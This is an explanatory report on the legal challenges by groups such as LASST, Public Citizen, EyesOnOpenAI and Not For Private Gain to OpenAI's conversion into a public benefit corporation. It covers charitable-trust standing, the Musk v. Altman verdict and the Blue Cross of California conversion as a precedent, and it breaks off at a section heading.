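# How public-interest legal groups have challenged the governance of frontier AI companies

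## OpenAI's change of structure and the groups that contested it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. Since January 2024, several American nonprofit groups have tried to influence who owns and controls these companies, mostly through petitions to state officials, court briefs, complaints and requests for public records. Most of that effort has focused on the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a charity in 2015. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. The charity still appoints the company's directors, and it owned about a quarter of the company when the deal closed.

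### Charities, charitable trusts and public benefit corporations

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of this history, is a charity under American law, which means it exists for a public purpose and has no owners. A charity can charge for its services, pay good salaries and own a company, but nobody may take its surplus as profit. In exchange, it gets tax advantages.

A charitable trust is the legal duty to use a charity's assets only for its stated purpose, even if its directors change their minds. Unlike a company's board, which can change its line of business, the board of a cancer charity cannot simply vote to spend the endowment on an opera house. OpenAI's founding papers contain such a commitment. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that in December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, cited clauses under which the nonprofit's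 assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Its directors must balance the shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and so is the clothing company Patagonia. The directors strike the balance themselves, and only shareholders can sue them for striking it badly, as Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plan, told the two attorneys general. (California's statutes also use the phrase "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit. In OpenAI's case it means the for-profit type that Delaware law provides for.)

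An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. In California, Rob Bonta's office has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, including those of out-of-state charities that operate there, according to his agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). In Delaware, where the founders incorporated OpenAI's nonprofit, Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice identified the beneficiaries in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

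### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was a research laboratory with no products when it announced itself in December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and other backers, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later counted only $137 million in cash donations, under a third of it from Musk, along with free or discounted computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The nonprofit's stated purpose has since become "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

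OpenAI came to think it needed more computing power than donations could pay for, and in 2019 it estimated the cost at something like $10 billion. So in March of that year it set up a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019) under the nonprofit, whose board controlled it. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors the multiple was 100, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested $1 billion the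 same year.

The board's power over the business was publicly tested in November 2023, when the directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and took Greg Brockman, another founder, off the board. Nearly all the staff backed the two men, and Altman was chief executive again within days. OpenAI said in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit came out of the episode stronger, having added five independent directors over the following months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline.

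*What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published by Transformer, recounts press reports less than a year later that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 in response to that news. Bonta's office asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, The Markup (2025) reported. On 27 December 2024 the company published its plan. The business would become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In effect, the nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with no authority over the AI.

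OpenAI argued that it had to change its structure to raise enough money. Building frontier models now required hundreds of billions of dollars, it said, and at that scale investors wanted conventional shares, which every significant competitor could offer them. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. In a court filing that Not For Private Gain quoted, the company said that if it failed to simplify its capital structure, some investors could withhold promised funds or demand their money back with interest. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had tied tens of billions of dollars to the conversion. These conditions were real, and SoftBank approved its last $22.5 billion when the deal went through, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who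 followed the dispute, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the need as urgent. OpenAI also gave a reason that concerned control more than shares, writing in the December plan that under the old structure the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC (OpenAI, 2025). It credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI kept the financial part of the plan, which would remove the profit caps and give everyone ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the caps "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but that there were now many.

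The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, plus a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them. At closing, the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who serves only on the nonprofit's. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on written conditions, the restructuring agreements, which give the nonprofit its strongest powers over safety and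 security. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that the stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

### The groups

None of the groups that contested the change had a vote on it. Some wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge of the technology, while others cared more about the nonprofit's wealth, which they wanted an independent charity to hold.

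Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is the law organisation among the groups that contested OpenAI's change of structure. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded it in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for AI whistleblowers. LASST works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Its lawyers write amicus briefs (arguments submitted to a court by someone outside the case), file public-records requests and follow AI cases that might set useful precedents. It also runs a fund that pays the legal costs of AI safety whistleblowers. LASST helped write the brief that Encode, a policy group, filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

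Public Citizen is a much older and broader consumer-advocacy group that lobbies and litigates. It contacted state officials about OpenAI in 2024, before the company had published any restructuring plan. It was not satisfied with the October 2025 outcome, and its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory".

Encode (2025) describes itself as youth-led, and does policy advocacy and public education on AI. The Midas Project is a watchdog that monitors AI companies and publishes what it finds. Neither is a law organisation, though Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, became one of the most active people in the dispute. The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, assembled the OpenAI Files, a collection that documents potential conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors.

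The other three are coalitions. Not For Private Gain grew out of an April 2025 open letter to both attorneys general. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped organise the letter. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did Whitmer of LASST, Calvin and a colleague from Encode, several law professors, and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The signatories asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that no payment for the nonprofit's stake could serve its purpose as well as control of a leading AI company.

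EyesOnOpenAI began among California's charities. On 9 April 2025 more than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta, including large foundations, the Teamsters' public affairs council, unions of grocery and care workers, and civic groups such as LatinoProsperity. They asked him to halt the conversion until he had determined the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, told KQED. The petitioners took the name EyesOnOpenAI that summer, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy counts more than 60 members. They continued their campaign after the May 2025 revision. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that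 they met Bonta that month, wrote to him again in June, and asked for a new nonprofit with its own board and the authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations.

Nonprofits, researchers and consumer advocates founded the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, according to Tech Report, but OpenAI has asked whether it has ties to Musk. The coalition wrote letters and was also behind a California bill, AB 501, that would have blocked the conversion. In April 2025, the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Diane Papan, replaced its text with provisions on aircraft liens. Her office said the original subject needed more time and study.

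These groups overlap a good deal. Several of Not For Private Gain's organisers and authors came from LASST and Encode. In August 2025, that coalition's lead authors joined The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI in publishing a letter asking OpenAI seven questions about its plans, which more than 100 people and organisations signed. The number of letters the attorneys general received is therefore a poor guide to how many independent people and groups were behind them.

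### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches as a nonprofit |
| March 2019 | The nonprofit creates a capped-profit business under its control |
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
| September 2024 | The press reports a plan to end the nonprofit's control |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general opens her review |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC outside the nonprofit's control |
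| 9 April 2025 | More than fifty California groups petition Bonta |
| April 2025 | Not For Private Gain publishes its first letter |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| 15 May 2025 | OpenAI answers the California petition in a letter to Bonta |
| 4 August 2025 | Three of the groups' networks publish a joint open letter |
| 27–28 October 2025 | California and Delaware agree not to object, and the deal closes |
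| September 2026 | Not For Private Gain publishes a review of OpenAI's compliance |

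## Who may enforce a charity's purpose in court

Most of the groups that objected to OpenAI's plans had no right to sue, so they petitioned officials instead. A court hears a claim only from someone with standing, the right to bring that claim, which usually depends on having a personal stake in the result. A customer cheated by a company has such a stake, but a charity's beneficiaries are generally too large and vague a class for any one of them to qualify, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. By a tradition that goes back to the early common law, the attorney general represents the public in such cases, as Traynor (1964) explained for the Supreme Court of California in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*.

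### Who can sue in California and Delaware

*Holt* also allowed some people besides the attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose in California's courts. The college trained osteopaths, physicians whose schooling especially emphasizes the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of its trustees voted to turn it into a conventional medical school and drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general declined to help, saying the change would not harm the public interest, and argued that nobody else could bring the case.

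The court let the three trustees sue. It held that trustees are few, know the charity from the inside and already have a duty to look after it, so their lawsuits pose little risk of harassment. It also found that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purpose they were given for, and Traynor wrote that a different use is not lawful merely because it also serves the public.

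California's legislature wrote a wider rule into statute in 1978. Under Public.law's *Corporations Code section 5142*, these people may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or a member acting in its name
- one of its officers or directors
- anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back
- the attorney general
- anyone to whom the attorney general grants relator status, which is permission to sue in the public's name

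Those who sue without needing the attorney general's permission must still notify him, and he can join the case.

Courts have interpreted insiders' right to sue broadly. Debra Turner, a director of a San Diego foundation, sued her fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. After they declined to re-elect her, the lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director. The California Supreme Court reinstated it in *Turner v. Victoria*. Guerrero (2023) wrote that if removal ended a lawsuit, directors accused of wrongdoing could escape it by voting out their accuser.

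The statutory list does not mention donors, but courts have let some sue as people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust. A California appeal court allowed a suit by a foundation that had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, and alleged that the university had not appointed anyone qualified to fill it, according to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published on FindLaw. The same ruling quotes the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which lets the person who set up a charitable trust enforce it, along with trustees, public officials and others with a special interest. Members of the public who simply care about the cause do not qualify.

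The attorneys general of both Delaware and California oversee OpenAI, since states generally give their attorneys general authority over nonprofits formed or operating within their borders, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the charity's beneficiaries in that state. In practice, then, an outside group that had no seat on OpenAI's board and had never donated to it had two officials to persuade.

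### Four routes for an outside group

Suppose a charity owns a research institute and agrees to sell it to a company for $40 million. A local civic group has an expert's valuation of $100 million and thinks the charity is giving away the difference.

If the group sues directly, a judge will probably dismiss the case before looking at either figure, because the group is not on the list in section 5142. This happened to a regional group of Narcotics Anonymous members that sued the organisation holding the rights to the fellowship's publications. A California appeal court found that the regional group had not created the trust and so could not enforce it, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The court added that the "special interest" exception covers only irrevocable trusts.

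The civic group might instead find a director, or a donor who gave money specifically for the institute, to bring the case. That plaintiff could ask the court to stop the sale or award damages. Section 5142 lets a judge cancel a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the case and cancellation is fair. Timing would also matter, because the judge cannot undo the sale if the buyer has already paid in good faith, without knowing that the charity's purpose restricted the assets.

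The group could also apply to the attorney general for relator status. With his permission, it could seek the same remedies as a director. It would not need a personal stake, and having one would count against it. But the attorney general can refuse, and he may be especially reluctant if he is already negotiating with the charity.

A petition costs less and requires nobody's permission. The group would send the attorney general its valuation and ask him to act. He has broad enforcement powers under California law and could demand documents, press the charity for a better price or go to court. If he did nothing, the group would have little recourse. Still, petitions sometimes get answers. OpenAI replied in detail about five weeks after California groups petitioned Bonta in April 2025. A petition can also draw on someone else's lawsuit. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that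 OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes a letter in which the group urged Bonta a second time to investigate, citing claims from a suit by Musk.

A public-interest group can file an amicus brief only after somebody else has sued. The group could explain to the judge why the price is too low and what the public would lose. It could not add claims, question witnesses or appeal, and the judge would be free to ignore the brief. The group would also depend on a plaintiff it did not choose. If that plaintiff settled, or lost for reasons specific to that plaintiff, the court might never consider the price.

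### Musk v. Altman

Musk, a donor and competitor, brought the largest lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, left its board in 2018, and founded the rival company xAI in 2023. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California, arguing that they had used charitable donations to build a business for private gain.

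By November 2024 the case had grown to 26 claims. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had joined as plaintiffs, and the new defendants included Microsoft and Bonta. Bonta was named because he had not answered Musk's requests that he join as a plaintiff, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

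#### The first ruling and the amicus briefs

Musk asked the court to freeze OpenAI's conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, saying it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. That was too uncertain to justify an emergency order. But if there was a trust, she wrote, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) took this as a strong sign that she would be inclined to block the plan if a trust existed. She offered an early trial on the central claims because of the public interest at stake.

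Encode's brief, which LASST helped write, supported Musk's request for the freeze. Jennings, who was conducting her own review of OpenAI, also filed a brief. The court accepted both, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered another brief that opposed the nonprofit's loss of control.

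Accepting a brief commits a judge to very little, and these briefs seem to have had at most a small effect on the rulings. Encode did not get the freeze it wanted. When Gonzalez Rogers later explained at length why Musk could sue, she relied on California precedents, the Restatement and the parties' own evidence. The briefs probably had more effect outside the courtroom, because they formally presented the groups' arguments while both attorneys general were still deciding what to do.

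#### California refuses relator status

Musk and Zilis also asked Bonta's office for relator status, which it refused on 14 April 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians and that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for himself. She added, "As a general rule, a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought" (quoted in MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025).

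Her suspicion clearly stemmed from a bid two months earlier, when a group of investors led by Musk made an unsolicited offer of about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI submitted the office's refusal to Gonzalez Rogers the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

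Musk's side asked Bonta's office to reconsider and told the judge it might take the matter to a state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). In June Noble refused, writing that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that the office was replying only as a courtesy, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

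#### Musk's standing as a donor

The refusal did not end the case, because Musk could still sue as a donor. Gonzalez Rogers had accepted this in a footnote to her March 2025 ruling, and she explained why in January 2026, when OpenAI asked her to decide the case in its favour without a trial. She cited the case about the UCLA professorship, the Restatement, and a remark in *Holt* that donors have an interest in how a charity uses gifts made for a particular purpose.

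OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in much of his money before it reached OpenAI, because he had sent it through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. The firm legally owns the money in the account and passes it to charities on the donor's advice. The judge disagreed with OpenAI because Musk had advised the funds to give it the money, and they had done so. She wrote that a contrary rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

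Whether a trust existed was a separate question. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source (free for others to use and modify). OpenAI said he had simply supported its general mission. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on each side to leave the question for trial, according to FindLaw.

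The federal judge's ruling on standing helped donors, but not a group that had never given OpenAI money. State courts also do not have to follow a federal judge's reading of California law.

#### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). That left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (wrongly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense), and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity, and a court order unwinding OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off OpenAI's board.

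The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and much of it concerned OpenAI's early history. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, which asked whether Musk had sued in time, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. Since he sued in August 2024, the claim was late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021.

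Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion on terms that he said removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for that company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, though he did ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. The jury sided with OpenAI.

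The jury's role was only advisory, so the judge made the decision. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she adopted the verdict as the court's own the same day. She also dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quoted her as saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The court had begun hearing evidence about remedies while the jury deliberated. An expert witness for Musk, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour when the verdict came.

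#### What the verdict left undecided

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke it, whether anyone had profited unjustly, or whether the restructuring of October 2025 was lawful. Their answer was therefore much narrower than the account given to reporters by William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence and said they had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Daily Journal quotes Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, making much the same point about the verdict's limits: "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust."

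The finding that Musk sued too late also depended largely on what he knew about OpenAI and when. It therefore does not settle whether another claimant would be too late, least of all an attorney general objecting to something OpenAI did after 2025.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder (2026) reported that he called the verdict a "calendar technicality". According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also said that it set a precedent for looting charities. The appeal will be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers noted that when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that a successful appeal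 on such a point would be very unusual. If Musk won, the result would probably be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken a trust.

In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had split Musk's claims into two phases, and the trial covered what remained of the first. The jury did not consider the claims she had held back for the second phase or OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

### Should officials keep this power to themselves?

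*Musk v. Altman* supports the case for leaving enforcement to officials. If anyone who benefits from a charity could sue it, anyone on earth could sue OpenAI, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. Charities would spend their money on lawyers, and some plaintiffs would be competitors claiming to speak for the public. Musk tried to buy OpenAI while asking a court to protect it from private greed. Meta, also a competitor, wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop the conversion, according to The Markup. An attorney general can use a good argument from such a letter and still control the case.

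Sincere plaintiffs would also cause problems, because they want different things. If EyesOnOpenAI had sued to move the nonprofit's wealth to independent charities, and Not For Private Gain had sued to keep the nonprofit in control, OpenAI might have faced conflicting court orders. Someone has to choose between such aims, and an attorney general is at least accountable to the public for that choice.

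The first argument on the other side is that attorneys general have limited resources. California had more than 110,000 registered charities in 2021, with over $850 billion in assets. Its attorney general told the state's supreme court in Turner's case that he could not "work alone" and could never know a charity's affairs as well as its directors do. The court agreed, and Guerrero gave this as a reason to protect directors who sue. But directors can help only if one of them objects. OpenAI's directors approved the restructuring, so director suits, the law's main substitute for action by an attorney general, were of no use to outsiders who thought the whole board was wrong.

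Officials can also make mistakes or lack the will to act. In *Holt*, the attorney general had investigated the college's plan and approved it under the wrong legal test, and only the three trustees' lawsuit exposed the mistake. An official may decide that a long fight with a rich company is not worth pursuing, or settle for less than a court would have ordered. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when this happens, since an attorney general usually investigates in private. A lawsuit forces documents into the open. Musk's lawsuit produced testimony that advocacy groups later used, and notes from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

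Both attorneys general spent a year or more on OpenAI's case, but the groups could not challenge the officials' judgment in court if they disliked the result. Relator status could in principle let them do so without allowing everyone to sue. Noble's main objection to Musk, that he seemed to want the assets for himself, would not apply to a charity or a union with nothing to gain. But the attorney general has to give permission, and is unlikely to give it to someone who wants to attack a settlement the attorney general has just signed.

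## What a charity is owed when its business goes private

Two of the campaigns aimed at Bonta and Jennings were largely about money. Public Citizen and the California charities that became EyesOnOpenAI both argued that a charity's assets must always be used for its charitable purpose, even if the charity stops running the business that produced them. OpenAI's restructuring would hand much of what its charity had built to private owners, so both campaigns wanted those owners to pay full value. They wanted the payment to go to an independent charity because, they argued, OpenAI's own board had failed to protect the assets.

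Public Citizen (2024) made this case first. On 9 January 2024, about seven weeks after Altman returned as chief executive, it asked Bonta to investigate whether the nonprofit still controlled its business and, if not, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, which California law allows when a charity fails to carry out its purpose. Letters followed in March, June, September and December 2024 and in September 2025, becoming more specific as OpenAI's plans became public.

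On 9 April, the California groups filed their argument as legal claims in the San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants and then sue. They wanted the lawsuit to stop the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. Any valuation would have to include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and be at least $97.4 billion, the amount Musk's group of investors had bid two months earlier. All the charitable assets would then go to charities with no ties to OpenAI and a record of work suited to its purpose.

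### How far the charity's duty reaches

Both campaigns relied on *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1953 decision of the California Supreme Court. The court ruled that a charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for its declared purpose, as if a donor had given them on that condition. The petitioners also cited *Holt* and a similar 1977 appeals court ruling, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, which stopped a corporation that had long run a hospital from spending its assets on medical clinics.

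The petitioners used these cases to attack a change OpenAI made to its certificate of incorporation in 2020. The change removed the nonprofit's original commitment to seek to open source its technology "when applicable". The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners noted that this happened soon after Microsoft's first investment, and concluded that private profit was the motive. OpenAI did not answer this claim in its letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, but the claim looks like one of the petition's weaker points, because "when applicable" gave the directors a lot of discretion and the petitioners themselves conceded that there are serious arguments against releasing AI openly.

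On the wider claim, OpenAI assumed for the sake of argument that the nonprofit held all its assets in trust. It said those assets were now mainly financial interests in the capped-profit company. It argued that the nonprofit had received fair value for the other assets it gave up in 2019 and still held what it received, so nobody had diverted anything. OpenAI added that the petitioners' precedents involved very different conduct, such as telemarketers who raised donations by fraud and a nonprofit that gave its assets to its own members for nothing.

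OpenAI's general point is sound. If a museum sells a building at a fair price, the museum's duty then applies to the money, and the buyer can do what it likes with the building. But OpenAI's defence works only if the price was fair, and the public had no way to check that.

### What left the nonprofit

According to the petitioners, the nonprofit's staff, research and computing resources all moved to the new company in 2019. By then the nonprofit had built OpenAI Gym, a widely used set of tools for testing AI that learns by trial and error, and GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The petitioners accepted that the transfer was technically lawful, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company.

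OpenAI told Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the company equal to the fair market value of what it transferred, in addition to its right to any profits above everyone's caps. An independent valuation commissioned by the nonprofit's board had set the amount. The letter did not include the amount or the valuer's name. The petitioners also said OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had, citing an annual filing from November 2020, some twenty months after it announced the new company.

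The petitioners also argued that the terms of Microsoft's later investment broke federal tax law, which forbids a charity to let its earnings benefit private parties. The terms were not fully public, but according to press reports, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2% during the second stage.

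OpenAI answered that investors and employees can profit from a charity's business without breaking that rule. It compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser and has partnered with Google and Yahoo. The comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, since Yahoo's deal was to provide Firefox's search engine, while Microsoft bought a claim on OpenAI's profits. But Bonta was probably the wrong official to hear the tax argument. His office had already said, when it refused Musk relator status, that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

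The most serious transfer was the one OpenAI announced in December 2024, which would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether. That was still the plan when the petitioners filed on 9 April. OpenAI had dropped that part of it by the time it answered the petition on 15 May, so it could accurately tell Bonta that the petitioners wanted to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated".

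Under the financial part of the plan, which also survived, the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company, including its right to profits above the caps, for ordinary shares in the new one. OpenAI insisted that this was not "a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". But the charity was still trading one asset for another, and someone had to value both.

### Blue Cross of California

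The advocates took their model for a fair price from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers, hospitals and other providers across the United States became for-profit companies. The conversions created more than 20 health foundations in California alone, with over $7 billion between them, according to *Health Philanthropy*. Two of these, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, signed the petition about OpenAI.

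Public Citizen's preferred example was Blue Cross of California. Blue Cross plans began as nonprofit hospital insurance around the start of the Depression. By the early 1990s California's plan was the state's largest health insurer and wanted to raise money on the stock market. It moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in early 1993 sold about a fifth of the subsidiary to the public for $517 million. It kept the rest and remained a nonprofit. Before the sale, Nettie Hoge of the advocacy group Consumers Union told the Los Angeles Times (1992) of concerns about charitable trusts.

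California required nonprofits that became for-profit companies to donate their full value to charity. But the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993) explained that the rule did not apply to Blue Cross, because it had sold only part of a subsidiary. Frank Hill, a state senator who helped negotiate the agreement, said that what Blue Cross had done was clearly legal but "just wasn't right". Blue Cross agreed to give $5 million a year for 20 years, and in return a legislator dropped the parts of a bill that would have forced it to pay.

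Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, oversaw conversions of health plans and thought $100 million was far too little. In spring 1994 he asked Blue Cross to give a new foundation at least 40% of its WellPoint shares. Blue Cross offered 12 million shares, worth $363 million, plus some cash. Harry Snyder of Consumers Union said Blue Cross had no right to keep holding the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994).

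That September, Blue Cross offered to put everything it owned, including 80 million shares worth $2.2 billion, into a new foundation, but it wanted its own 19 directors to run the foundation. Their chairman, Leonard Schaeffer, also sat on WellPoint's board. Consumers Union objected to this conflict of interest, which Mendoza had already raised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Plans to Use $2 Billion for Foundation* (1994). Consumers Union then released a leaked letter in which Mendoza told Blue Cross's directors that a buyer might want all of its assets. The group and some legislators suggested that an open sale might bring a higher price, the Los Angeles Times' *Letter Fuels Rumors of Buyer Interest in Blue Cross Assets* reported.

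A year later Mendoza approved a plan that depended on WellPoint's merger with another health company. Two charities were to receive $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares. The merger collapsed in December 1995 after the two chief executives fell out, but Mendoza said Blue Cross still had a duty to pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Sullivan's *Foundation* recounts that Blue Cross finally converted in mid-1996. It gave over $3.2 billion to the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Mendoza's department had hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how the foundations should work, and recruiters helped find the Endowment's directors, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004).

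The final payment was 32 times the first offer, even ignoring Blue Cross's plan to spread that offer over 20 years. WellPoint's good performance, which its general counsel later said had benefited the charities, cannot explain the largest increase. WellPoint's shares closed at $27.875 on the day of the $100 million agreement and at $27.625 on the day Blue Cross offered its whole stake.

Consumers Union's contribution is harder to judge. The group raised the issue before the share sale, rejected each partial offer, and kept the foundation's board and the possibility of a higher price in the news. But Mendoza had the power to withhold approval, and Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes much of the outcome to Blue Cross's political blunders, such as insulting an important legislator and annoying the governor.

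Other states often got much less. Nevada's plan moved its assets to Colorado before anyone valued them, and the state ended up with $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Virginia negotiated $175 million and used it for debt relief. Consumer groups had mixed results in court. In Georgia, nine groups won a settlement worth an estimated $70 million, Governing reported. In Colorado, groups argued that the buyer had revealed it was willing to pay $160 million instead of $155 million, but they lost on appeal.

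### How well the comparison fits

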